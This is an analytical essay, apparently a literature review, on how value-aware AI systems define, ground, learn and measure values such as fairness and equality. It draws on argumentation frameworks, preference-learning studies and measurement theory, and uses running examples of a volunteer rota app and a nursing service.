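Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy has no level for norms. Its properties measure how fair a situation is but don't specify what anyone must do about it. This matters because one norm can lead to several requirements. Instead of rejecting requests, the app could give badges to volunteers, an incentive Osman and d'Inverno mention in the 2023 version. A member could accept the value, the norm and the count of requests and offers, and still object to rejecting a request from someone who has just broken a leg. In van de Poel's hierarchy, this is a dispute about the requirement, which the taxonomy has no place to record.

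The taxonomy has a place for readings that nobody has adopted yet, which makes changes of mind easier to represent. Osman and d'Inverno summarise five ways van de Poel thinks values can change. New values can emerge. A value can become more or less relevant in a particular context, or more or less important. People can conceive of a value differently, or specify it differently in norms and requirements. The group supporting older people had a different conception of fairness. The designer who adds p₁ to p₂ changes only the specification, because p₁ and p₂ both test for balanced give and take. A program that stores only the tests would treat both changes as one condition replacing another.

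### When the value is not in the program

Many rules have an unstated moral purpose. Serramia and colleagues observe that legislators may have ethics in mind when they make norms but only sometimes consider moral values explicitly. For example, the school-places program by Joaquín Arias and colleagues, discussed in Morgan and Wyner's review, serves equality only through conditions such as a grade threshold.

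This kind of implicit representation has advantages. Parents can check whether a child meets a grade threshold, and two officials who apply the rule should get the same answer. Both would be harder if the program weighed each application by how much it contributed to equality. The designers also don't have to define equality before the school year starts.

The disadvantage appears when the conditions stop serving their purpose. Suppose private tutoring spreads among richer families and their children start to pass the threshold more often. The program keeps applying the same condition, and the gap between rich and poor pupils widens. The program doesn't represent the gap, so it can't report the problem.

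Adding the word "equality" wouldn't solve this problem by itself. If a designer placed an "equality" label above the existing conditions and gave it an importance of 1, the program would make the same decisions. It would also report that those decisions were fully aligned with equality, because every pupil it admitted met the conditions. To detect the widening gap, the program needs a separate property for the outcome, such as the difference in admission rates between richer and poorer districts. Representing a value explicitly is therefore most useful when the test of the value is independent of the rule meant to serve it.

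### Can conditions replace the concept?

Even a good set of conditions may leave out the criticism that a moral word carries. Calling an arrangement unfair usually criticises it, whereas reporting that a member has made ten requests and one offer does not yet do so. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate "thick", a term Bernard Williams made popular in the 1980s. Cruelty and courage are standard examples. "Good" and "wrong" are thin by comparison, since they evaluate something without describing it much. Fairness is less descriptive than cruelty, but calling a division of work unfair still tells people more about it than calling it bad.

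R. M. Hare thought that a thick concept like "courageous" combines a description with an evaluation, and that another person could use the same description without the evaluation. If he was right, a taxonomy can represent both parts of fairness, because the property is the description and its importance stands in for the evaluation. A program that stores "tasks are spread evenly" with an importance of 0.9 has both the condition and a measure of how much people care about it.

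John McDowell doubted that the descriptive part can always be isolated in this way. He thought the things people call by an evaluative word may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise without understanding the point of the evaluation. The outsider could memorise the cases so far and still not know how to classify the next one. The two communities fit this picture fairly well. Someone who had learned from the single parents that fairness meant requests ≤ offers would have judged fairness wrongly among the older people. The volunteers avoided this mistake, presumably because they understood what comparing requests and offers was supposed to achieve.

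A defender of Hare could reply that the first description was just incomplete. The full condition might be that people able to help should not ask for more than they offer, and that those who do help should share the work equally. This covers both communities, but it doesn't cover the member with a broken leg unless "able to help" already excludes them. Each repair adds a phrase that somebody has to interpret, and deciding who is able to help may itself require a view about what is fair to expect of people. A complete description of fairness may still exist, but nobody has produced one, and designers have to work without it.

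A designer doesn't need a theory of fairness to write a useful test. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is useful even though some people drive dangerously at 25 and an ambulance may be right to go at 50. It separates most of the safe driving from most of the dangerous driving on a particular kind of road, and an authority can change it if there are too many accidents. Similarly, the test requests ≤ offers only has to match the single parents' judgements well enough in the cases that come up in their app, and they can revise it when it doesn't. The group supporting older people could see that the first test was wrong for them without having a theory of fairness.

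I think this reply refutes the charge that grounding a value is impossible, but it relies on people who still have the concept. They need to notice when a test goes wrong, which the results won't show, since a member who games p₁ still passes. They also need some power to change the test. A volunteer blocked by the app can complain to the other members, who know what the rule was for. A family that loses a school place is in a worse position if the officials can confirm only that the child missed the threshold.

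The reply also limits how widely a community's specification can be used elsewhere. An agent that used the single parents' test in the older people's group would apply it correctly but treat people badly until somebody objected. It would do better to store the inference from the test's result to fairness as a defeasible argument, as Verheij's DefLog allows. The objection "these members are not expected to volunteer" could then defeat it. But somebody would still have to supply that objection, or the agent would need another way to find out what the group means by fairness.

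## Learning what a value means from people's choices and judgements

Members of a volunteer group may struggle to define fairness but find it easy to say which of two rotas is fairer. A program can learn a test for fairness from many such comparisons, so nobody has to write one. If the program also observes which rotas people choose, it can estimate how much they care about fairness compared with, say, getting the work done quickly.

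### Learning meanings and weights

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for learning both what values mean and how much weight each agent gives them. It assumes that somebody has already listed the relevant values. For each value, the program learns an alignment function, which scores every option by how well it serves that value. Together these functions form the grounding. The program then learns each agent's value system, which here means the agent's set of weights for the values.

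The running example is a driver who can cross the city centre or take a highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway totals −5.4. The driver therefore takes the highway, even though efficiency matters more to them and the city route is more efficient.

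The method builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward. Each value has its own reward function, which scores every action in every state. The score of a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, is the sum of these rewards. The program learns the function for one value as follows:

1. People compare pairs of trajectories and report how much better one serves the value. The answer is a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie and a number near 1 means that the first trajectory is much better.
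2. A neural network scores the two trajectories. Call the scores a and b.
3. The program turns the scores into a predicted answer, eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ). Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give 0.73.
4. The program adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to people's answers, and returns to step 2.

To find an agent's weights, the program uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it:

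1. The program guesses a set of weights.
2. It works out how an agent with those weights would behave.
3. It compares how often this imagined agent and the real one take each action in each state.
4. It changes the weights to reduce the difference, and returns to step 2.

People's choices alone would be a poor guide to what they mean by a value such as fairness. Someone who always picks the fairest of three rotas never reveals which of the other two they think is fairer, so the program also needs them to compare those two directly.

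The method assumes that an agent chooses whatever scores best by its values, that the weighted scores add up, and that no weight is negative. It also assumes that everyone understands each value in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption can fail, citing the two readings of fairness from the uHelp app. If the single parents and the group supporting older people answered the same questions, the program would try to learn a single meaning of fairness from groups that understand it differently.

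### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose values and weights they had chosen, so they could check what the program learned. In one simulation, a firefighter in a burning high-rise decides when to evacuate people, contain the fire or prepare equipment. The values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. In the other, called Roadworld, drivers cross a road network based on part of Shanghai, and the values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

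The program trained on 10,000 pairs of trajectories for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then tested the learned functions on 1,000 random pairs under various weights. The functions ordered at least 98.7% of the firefighters' pairs, and all of the drivers', as the true functions did. The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the drivers' network had only three inputs (fuel use, discomfort and travel time), and each was the definition of one of the values.

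The learned weights for the firefighters were within 0.002 of the true ones on average. But the program worked from the agents' exact decision rules, whereas anyone studying people would have only a sample of their behaviour.

In Roadworld, the program reproduced every driver's choice of route, apart from ties, but it got some of the weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads also use less fuel in this network, so a driver who cares about time and one who also cares about fuel take the same routes.

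The error would matter if fuel and time were no longer correlated. Suppose a new road is as comfortable as the old one and scores 0.5 better for efficiency but 4 worse for sustainability. The real driver gains 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.34 by taking it and loses nothing. Under the learned weights, the gain is 0.22 and the loss is 0.59, so a navigation system using them would keep the driver on the old road.

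### When a different meaning explains the same choice

In Roadworld, the program already had the right meanings for the values when it estimated their weights. If the meanings are uncertain too, even more explanations fit the same behaviour.

Suppose a coordinator has to choose between two rotas. One gives most of the tasks to Ann, who has asked for more help than anyone else, and it gets the work done sooner. The other spreads the tasks evenly but takes longer. The coordinator chooses the first. If each rota scores 1 or 0 for fairness and for speed, and the two weights add up to 1, the choice has at least these explanations:

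| What the coordinator means by fairness | Fairer rota | Faster rota | Weight on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even workload | The even one | Ann's | Less than 0.5 |
| Giving as much help as one receives | Ann's | Ann's | Anything from 0 to 1 |

The coordinator may care very little about fairness, or may care only about fairness. If giving Ann more work were always faster, watching the coordinator choose a hundred more rotas would not show which. The program needs a case in which the even rota is faster. A coordinator who wants an even workload would then choose it, while one who cares mainly about reciprocity would still give Ann more work. The program could also ask the coordinator which rota is fairer, separately from which one they would choose.

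Knowing which option is fairer still doesn't determine the weights, because they depend on the units used to score each value. If the efficiency scores in the driver's example were twice as large, equal weights would give the same totals of −5.6 and −5.4. The same driver could then be described as caring twice as much about efficiency or as caring about both values equally, depending on the units.

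Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues deal with this by asking how much better one trajectory is than another. They prove that if the answers are exact and a chain of comparisons links the trajectories, the answers determine the trajectories' scores up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. People can't give exact answers, so they suggest asking people to rate each trajectory and putting the ratings into the formula. The rating scale then sets the units. If people rate fairness out of ten and speed out of five, differences in fairness will probably come out about twice as large, and the weight on fairness will be smaller to compensate. The weights can still show that one person cares more about fairness than another does, provided both use the same scales, but they are much weaker evidence that either person cares more about fairness than about speed.

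*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* gives an example in which the exact scores determine whether any weights on the values can match an agent's preferences. The agent prefers option 1 to option 2, and option 2 to option 3. Option 1 scores 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, and option 2 scores the reverse. Option 3 lies in between on both values. If it scores 0.3 on each, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the three options totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the agent's preferences. If it scores 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second, no weights work, because preferring option 1 to option 2 requires a larger weight on the first value, while preferring option 2 to option 3 requires a larger weight on the second. Both sets of scores agree with everything the agent has said about which options serve each value better.

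The paper concludes that a program should learn meanings and weights together, so that people's choices help determine the scores. This solves the problem in the example, but it also lets the program adjust the meaning of a value to fit what people chose.

### What Swiss passengers meant by comfort

The same paper tests its method on a survey in which 388 people in Switzerland each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The paper assumes that the passengers cared about time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

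No passenger said which route was more comfortable, so the paper supplies its own labels. A faster route counts as more time-efficient, a cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and one with fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable. In the 28% of cases where a route was better in only one of these last two ways, the program could choose which route to label more comfortable.

With one set of weights for everybody, the program put almost all the weight on comfort and matched 80.7% of the choices. The paper suggests that, in the 28% of cases where it could, the program may have fitted a passenger's choice by classing the chosen route as the more comfortable one, whatever the passenger thought. To the extent that it did, "comfort" meant whatever people preferred.

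Two comparisons in the paper's supplement show how fitting choices can conflict with keeping the meanings fixed:

| How the program learned | Choices matched | Agreement with the value labels |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings first, then weights | 75.0% | 100% |
| Meanings and weights together | 80.7% | 100% |
| From choices alone | 96.4% | About 50% or less |

The program that learned only from people's choices matched those choices best, but its functions for time, cost and comfort agreed with the labels about as often as chance. So a good fit to people's choices is not evidence that a program has learned what their values mean.

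The paper's main result comes from dividing the passengers into three groups with different weights, which raises the share of matched choices to 84.5%. About 262 people put comfort first, 88 put time first and 38 put cost first. The program had no information about why people were travelling, but business travellers were more than twice as common in the time-first group as among all passengers, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the cost-first group. This is some evidence that the weights reflect real differences between people, although the cost-first finding rests on about six shoppers.

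*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), extends the method to sequences of actions. The new program queries the agents, which are all simulated, while it is still learning. In one test, cars balance reaching their destination against pedestrian safety and the comfort of avoiding bumpy roads. The table compares the new program with an earlier algorithm on judgements not used to train either.

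| | Overall preferences | Achievement | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New program | 90.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% | 74.8% |
| Earlier algorithm | 89.0% | 88.4% | 75.0% | 64.9% |

The two programs match the agents' overall preferences almost equally well, but the earlier one is much worse at judging which trip is safer or more comfortable. The new program also sorted the agents into four to six groups, although the designers had given them 14 different sets of weights.

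### Finding values in written arguments

People also reveal their values when they argue. A program that recognised the value behind an argument could supply the labels that designers otherwise have to write themselves for a value-based argumentation framework.

*Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (2018) tested whether people assign the same values to other people's arguments. Participants chose from eight values, in three broader groups, and agreed on the group roughly 81% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on earlier arguments picked the participants' value 49.9% of the time and the right group 76.7%. However, "family" and "responsibility" accounted for about 73% of the arguments. If the test arguments had the same mix, always guessing the more common of the two would have been right more than a third of the time.

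In 2022, Kiesel and colleagues published a larger dataset with a list of 54 values, grouped into broader categories that come mainly from Schwartz's work. For each argument, three annotators answered a yes/no question about every value. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues (2023) used the same procedure to add 4,780 arguments, which took 774,360 answers. They did this for a shared task, a competition in which teams build classifiers for the same data. The competition used only the broader categories.

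Annotators spent little time on each of the 54 values they were asked about. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), which uses 5,270 of the arguments, reports that they spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value, including the time to read the argument. All the annotators had a Western background, although the arguments that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added include some from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of sermons and sayings attributed to the caliph Ali. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues checked those annotations themselves and corrected them where necessary. They did the same where MACE, the tool that combined the annotators' answers, was only about 50% confident in the result.

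A classifier trained on annotators' judgements usually learns one answer per question, so it treats disagreement between them as noise. *Will Annotators Disagree?* instead tries to identify the arguments that people will read differently. This approach seems right for values, because two careful readers can disagree about whether an argument for lower taxes appeals to fairness.

Measuring disagreement is harder than it sounds. For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three annotators judged whether each of 698 values, rights and duties was relevant to a given situation. Any two of them gave the same answer 90.3% of the time. But Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.073, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The formula is

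kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The 90.3% agreement and low kappa imply that the annotators would have agreed almost 90% of the time by chance, presumably because they called nearly everything relevant. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show that they could tell a relevant value from an irrelevant one. But they weren't necessarily careless, since they would have had little to disagree about if nearly every item really was relevant.

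Recent studies often ask a language model to do the labelling. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit, each with two options, and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. It produced 2,288 values, which they grouped into four broad ones. Two of the researchers reviewed 800 of the labels and both accepted 92% of them, with a kappa of 0.833. This is much better than the result in *Value Kaleidoscope*, but the reviewers saw GPT-4o's label and justification before judging. They were checking whether the label was reasonable, and several different labels could be reasonable for the same option. A stricter test would ask people to name the value themselves and then compare their answers with GPT-4o's.

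Chen and colleagues then asked three models to choose between the options, and all three favoured "Exploration & Growth" over "Benevolence & Connection". In one dilemma, someone is choosing between moving to a city, which GPT-4o labels "fulfilment", and staying in a small town, which it labels "stability". A model that recommended the city because jobs there are more secure would count as preferring fulfilment. The result therefore depends on the labels as well as on the models' preferences.

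### How to show that a score measures fairness

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or social status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results for similar inputs, and it has construct validity to the extent that it captures the concept it is meant to measure. A measure can be accurate in one sense and still lack validity. In one of the paper's examples, American hospitals used a program to find the patients who most needed extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated high costs as a sign of great need. Black patients made up only 18% of those selected. Better predictions of cost would not have corrected this, because Black patients had less access to care and so had cost less than white patients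 with the same needs.

A learned fairness score could go wrong in the same way if fair rotas in the training data also tended to be fast ones. Jacobs and Wallach describe several checks, which would look something like this for the volunteers' rotas:

| Check | What to ask about the fairness score |
|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Would the same rota get the same score next month, if nothing relevant had changed? |
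| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to the members? |
| Content validity | Does the score cover everything the group means by fairness, such as how tiring each task is, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with another measure of fairness that people already have reason to trust? |
| Discriminant validity | When the fair rota is the slow one, does the score follow fairness or speed? |
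| Predictive validity | Does it predict something outside the training data, such as which rotas members complain about? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already have reason to believe about fairness, for example that members stay longer in groups with fair rotas? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to the group once the app starts using the score? |

The studies of simulated agents checked convergent validity in the strongest possible way, by comparing the learned functions with the true ones. This shows that the method can recover a value written into a simulation, but not that a volunteer's idea of fairness has the form the method assumes. The Swiss study's perfect agreement with its labels is weaker evidence, because the labels came from the paper's own definition of comfort. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can give a false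 sense of security.

The comparison with passengers' reasons for travelling tests predictive validity, since the program was not given those reasons. But it supports the weights more than the meanings, because business travellers would put time first whether or not the program had learned correctly what comfort means.

All three learning studies tested reliability by repeating their training with different random starting points, and the results for the simulated cars varied noticeably between runs. None of the studies asked a person the same question twice. Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the two options and found that about 92.5% of the models' choices stayed the same, but this tests the choices, not GPT-4o's labels. Repeating the labelling would reveal random errors but not systematic ones, such as describing every move to a city as fulfilment. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025),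 which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, treats random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

Discriminant validity matters most for separating fairness from something correlated with it, but the learning studies tested it least. Roadworld showed what can go wrong when two values are correlated, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not test the learned weights on roads where using less fuel doesn't mean taking less time. With real volunteers, the test would be easy to run. The researchers could write twenty pairs of rotas in which the fairer one is slower, ask the members which is fairer, and check whether the score ranks them the same way.

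Even a score that passed this test would be valid only for one understanding of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its critics called it unfair because it wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its makers replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. When the two groups reoffend at different rates, a program like this can't satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, so better measurement could not have settled the dispute.

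If half the volunteers thought an even workload was fair and the other half wanted reciprocity, a learned function could agree with at most half of them whenever the two ideas conflicted. The designers could at least detect the dispute from the low rate of agreement, provided they reported that rate for each question instead of averaging it with the easy cases.

The members may also change their behaviour once the app uses the score. Jacobs and Wallach report that when American school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test results, some teachers began teaching to the test. If volunteers gamed a learned score, as they could game uHelp's count of offers, the score would no longer measure fairness, even if it had passed every earlier check.

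## What a shared definition would have to settle

Two programs can start from the same facts and the same values and still recommend different actions, because they define "value" differently. For example, an imaginary nursing service visits two patients at home, A for 8 hours a week and B for 2. Plan X would give them 5 hours each, and plan Y would give A 7 hours and B 4. The service cares about equality, meaning a smaller gap between the patients' hours, and welfare, meaning more hours in total.

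| How the program represents the values | What it finds | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on changes | Both plans promote equality, and only Y promotes welfare | Y |
| Orderings of outcomes | X is better for equality, and Y is better for welfare | X if equality ranks first, Y if welfare does |
| Scores with equal weights | X gets 0.5 and Y gets 0.3 | X |
| The property "nobody below 4 hours" as the test of equality | Both plans pass, and Y gives more hours | Y |
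| The property "equal shares" as the test of equality | Only X passes | X, if equality ranks first |
| The norm "no patient may lose more than 2 hours" | X takes 3 hours from A | Y |

Going by the labels, Y is better because it promotes both values and X promotes only one. The labels don't show that X closes the whole gap while Y closes half of it. Whether Y wins still depends on how the program uses the labels. In Bench-Capon's original framework each argument has exactly one value, so Y has one argument from equality and another from welfare. If the service ranks equality first, the equality arguments for the two plans defeat each other, and the program has no unique answer. Y wins under every ranking only if the program ignores the value that both plans promote and decides by the remaining one.

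The scores measure equality by the share of the gap that a plan closes, and welfare by the proportional growth in total hours. X scores 1 on equality and 0 on welfare, which average 0.5. Y scores 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. X scores higher overall as long as equality has more than a sixth of the weight. But if the service measured welfare by progress towards a target of 12 hours, Y would score 0.5 on both values and its average would tie with X's.

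Unlike the other entries in the table, the norm removes X before the program compares anything, however much weight the service gives to equality.

### The choices behind the answers

Part of the disagreement is about what a value applies to. Bench-Capon attaches values to arguments, Atkinson and Bench-Capon to changes of state, *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* to propositions, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues to sequences of states and actions. Suppose A and B already had 5 hours each. Keeping this rota would get full credit under a value that applies to states, but none under one that applies to changes, since the gap wouldn't shrink. To distinguish a manager who arrived at 7 and 4 hours by consulting both patients from one who gave in to the family that complained loudest, a value would have to apply to actions as well.

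A definition also has to settle whether values come in degrees. Signs are easier to agree on, because nobody disputes that both plans narrow the gap, while someone could object to measuring equality by the share of the gap closed. But a program with only signs would label a plan that merely added ten minutes to B's visits the same way as Y.

A shared definition would have to settle whether importance is part of a value. Osman and d'Inverno store a measure of importance with each reading of a value, while Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep the meaning of a value separate from the weight that an agent gives it. Suppose one manager gives equality half the weight and another gives it a tenth. The scores then favour X for the first manager and Y for the second (0.14 against 0.1). The managers hold different values under one name if importance is part of a value, but if it is separate, they agree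 on what equality means and disagree about how much it matters, which is more useful for them to know. A tolerance level, like the one in the contractualist framework, is easy to mistake for importance. With a tolerance level of 0.2 for welfare, the program would ignore Y's extra hour, even if the service gave great importance to larger changes.

Authors also disagree about whether a value has to be moral. Atkinson and Bench-Capon include tastes, such as preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate, among the legitimate reasons for choosing differently. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and defines values as "systematic preferences". *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends narrowing the scope by taking a position on what values are about, to exclude arbitrary goals and social pressures. If plan X saved the nurse a long drive, a broad definition would allow the nurse's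 convenience to be ranked alongside equality and welfare, or even above them. A narrow definition would exclude it, and the program would then need another way to account for the tiring drive.

A shared definition would have to settle whether the values belong to an individual, a group or a whole society. Hernández-Sánchez (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, notes that people differ both in how they interpret a value and in how important they think it is. The contractualist framework accepts an argument only if every agent accepts it. If A accepts only the argument for Y and B accepts only the argument for X, the service has no recommendation. Treating the values as the service's own avoids this problem but leaves out the patients' judgements. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI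 with human values and found that 91% don't specify which people's values they mean.

A shared definition would also have to separate values from goals and preferences. McKinlay and colleagues found that authors use the three terms interchangeably, and suggested a way to distinguish them. In their scheme, values are the most general and help an agent form goals, which are what it pursues in a particular context. Preferences are priorities between options, goals or values, so putting equality above welfare is a preference.

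The same condition can serve as a test of a value, as a goal or as a norm, depending on what the program does when the condition fails. For example, a third plan that gives A 9 hours and B 3 fails the condition "nobody below 4 hours". If the condition is a test of equality, the plan still wins for a service that ranks welfare first, because it gives 12 hours in total. If the condition is a goal, the service has to keep looking for a way to meet it. If it is a norm, the plan breaks a rule, and the extra hours may not justify that.

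Preferences are harder to keep apart from values because researchers often use them as evidence of values. In Smart and colleagues' sample, 79% of the papers don't define or describe values, and 82% use preferences as a proxy for them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that this treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing preference, and that the two belong at different levels of a hierarchy. For example, the program would receive Patient A's wish for afternoon visits and A's belief that nobody should go without care in the same form, as choices between rotas.

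Finally, a definition has to settle whether the meaning of a value may change with context. Suppose A is much sicker and needs 8 hours, while B needs only 2. The present rota would meet both patients' needs, but equal hours would leave A without enough care. Osman and d'Inverno would let the test for equality change, because they hold that the exact meaning of a value varies with context and over time. A designer who wants fixed meanings could instead add a new value, "care in proportion to need", and rank it against equality. Changing the test keeps one word for what people recognise as one concern, while adding a value makes the change easier to see because somebody has to put the new value on the list.

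McKinlay and colleagues point out that these changes happen at very different speeds. A care robot may have to reinterpret its values as it walks from a patient's room to a doctor's office. Societies change their interpretations over decades or centuries. People still understand honour, for example, but in many countries they may no longer defend it by fighting a duel. A program that takes the context as an input could handle the robot's case, but somebody would have to revise it to reflect the change in what honour requires.

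### Why authors choose differently

Some of the variety comes from what researchers wanted their programs to do. Bench-Capon wanted to model persuasion. To persuade a nursing manager, it helps to know which values the manager ranks highest, and labelling each argument with the value it promotes is enough to model this. The listener's ranking is the one that counts, because only the listener can be persuaded. In deliberation, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give no party's ranking priority, and part of the task is to find a ranking that everybody can accept.

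The use of labels also suited law, because a court has to find for one party or the other and can often manage with a reason for each side and a ranking. In 1993 the AI and law researchers Berman and Hafner proposed that when precedents support both sides, the court should decide for the side whose victory would better serve the purposes of the law. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat these purposes as values. The values belong to society rather than to the judge, because the decision will bind later courts.

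The values in a legal model also depend on how its author reads the case. In *Keeble v Hickergill* (1707), Keeble lured ducks to a rented pond to shoot and sell them, and Hickergill maliciously scared them away with gunfire. The court found for Keeble. Berman and Hafner thought this was because he was doing economically valuable work, while others think it was because he was on his own land. A general definition of "value" wouldn't settle which reading was right.

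Researchers who simulate societies or choose norms need numbers they can add up. Sierra and colleagues average their scores over thousands of games, and Serramia and colleagues search for the set of norms with the best total. Neither calculation is possible with signs alone. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy keeps the words for values as well as the tests because they work with people who have to agree on what a value means, including doctors at a Barcelona hospital who use four values from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice.

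Authors also borrow definitions from other disciplines. The idea of audiences in value-based argumentation comes from Perelman's work on law. McKinlay and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed rely on Schwartz's psychology, which they attribute to the evidence behind it and to a structure that is easy to program. Work on training AI models often borrows instead from economics, where an observer infers what people want from what they choose. Smart and colleagues found that 87% of the papers they reviewed use some form of utility maximisation, in which the agent tries to get the highest total score. But they built their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, at least three of them about learning from human feedback or preferences, so the figure describes that tradition better than it describes research on values in general.

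Designers adjust the values in a model to fit what its formalism can express. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's solution to the puzzle of the farmer, dog, chicken and seeds, the farmer values progress. Returning to an earlier position is a serious setback, while rowing one item back is a smaller one that may be necessary. The formalism marks both with a minus sign, which can't show that one is smaller. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore split progress into two values and rank one above the other, even though the farmer cares about only one kind of progress.

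Kaci and van der Torre instead changed the formalism so that the case for plan Y can be a single argument that promotes both equality and welfare.

### What one definition would offer

A common definition would make programs easier to compare. Morgan and Wyner want researchers to build realistic dilemmas and data for comparing their methods. The nursing case could be one of these dilemmas, but a benchmark needs a right answer. If the answer is X, a program that uses labels will fail, even if it has reasoned correctly from its labels. A researcher couldn't tell from the result whether the program had reasoned badly or its designer had chosen a different definition.

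Reuse is a problem for similar reasons. A service that has worked out good scores for equality can turn them into labels by keeping only the signs, but the signs alone aren't enough to recover the scores, so a service that has only labels has to do the work again if it buys a program that needs scores.

A shared definition would also help readers and customers. McKinlay and colleagues complain that imprecise terms make it hard to judge the state of research on value alignment. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that words like "values" and "fairness" often signal a concern without specifying what a system should be aligned with. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's language models to give access to its archives because the company claimed its training method was value-aligned. Customers can learn little from such a claim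 unless the company also explains which values it means and how it tested for them.

Leaving the word undefined doesn't make a program neutral, either. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, warn that researchers who don't explain what they mean by justice end up relying on some conception of it by default. In the nursing case, measuring equality in hours assumes that hours are what should be equal among the patients.

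That assumption shows how little a definition of "value" would settle. Everyone could agree that a value is an ordering of outcomes and still disagree about which rota is more equal. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) describes the same situation in fairness research, where many measures are incompatible and researchers choose among them case by case.

### Words that people will go on disputing

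The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some disputes over words can't be settled by a definition, even though the people in them are neither confused nor arguing in bad faith. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a game like skittles with no points or judges, in which whichever team plays best is the champion. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, and others in swerve or spin. Every throw has some of each, so each team's supporters can see what the others admire, but they never agree on which team is the champion.

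An essentially contested concept must meet seven conditions. It credits some achievement, the achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank those parts differently. What counts as the achievement can also change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. All sides trace their use to an example whose authority they accept, and their competition plausibly helps to maintain or develop what was good in that example. These last two conditions distinguish such a concept from one that is merely confused. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies the idea to professionalism in medicine, where rival camps both claim the physician William Osler as an ancestor and weight the parts of the ideal differently.

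Gallie includes social justice among the real cases. One side thinks justice means giving people what they merit, and the other thinks it means cooperating to secure the necessities of a worthwhile life for everyone. Equality in nursing care seems similar. People who favour equal shares and people who favour a minimum for everyone can both appeal to the ideal of a health service that neglects nobody, and each side can see the point of the other's test of equality. A designer who wrote one of these tests into the definition would be taking a side in the dispute.

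It doesn't follow that "value" is essentially contested. Calling something a value in a program doesn't credit it with an achievement, and researchers who use labels and researchers who use scores don't claim to be the true followers of a shared example. Their disagreement looks more like confusion, where one word covers several ideas that people only need to tell apart. Gallie mentions that people can sometimes settle a dispute over a word by agreeing to adopt a proposed meaning. Engineers routinely do this with technical terms, and his argument doesn't rule out doing the same with "value".

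A convention about "value" can decide part of a moral dispute about equality in advance by restricting what people can express. If values apply only to outcomes, a patient who thinks equality requires consulting everyone can't enter that view into the program. If every value needs a number, the program can't represent the view that a small gap for A and a large risk for B have no common measure.

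Leaving "value" open also has a practical benefit. Any label can count as a value, so the same method works for both property law and the farmer's river crossing, whereas a strict definition written for hospitals might be useless to a court.

Gallie thought that people who recognise a concept as contested might treat rival views as permanently useful criticism instead of as mistakes, and argue better as a result. He also thought that those who learn they will never convert their opponents may give up on argument and turn to force. Similarly, a majority in a nursing service might write its own test for equality into the program and stop listening to complaints.

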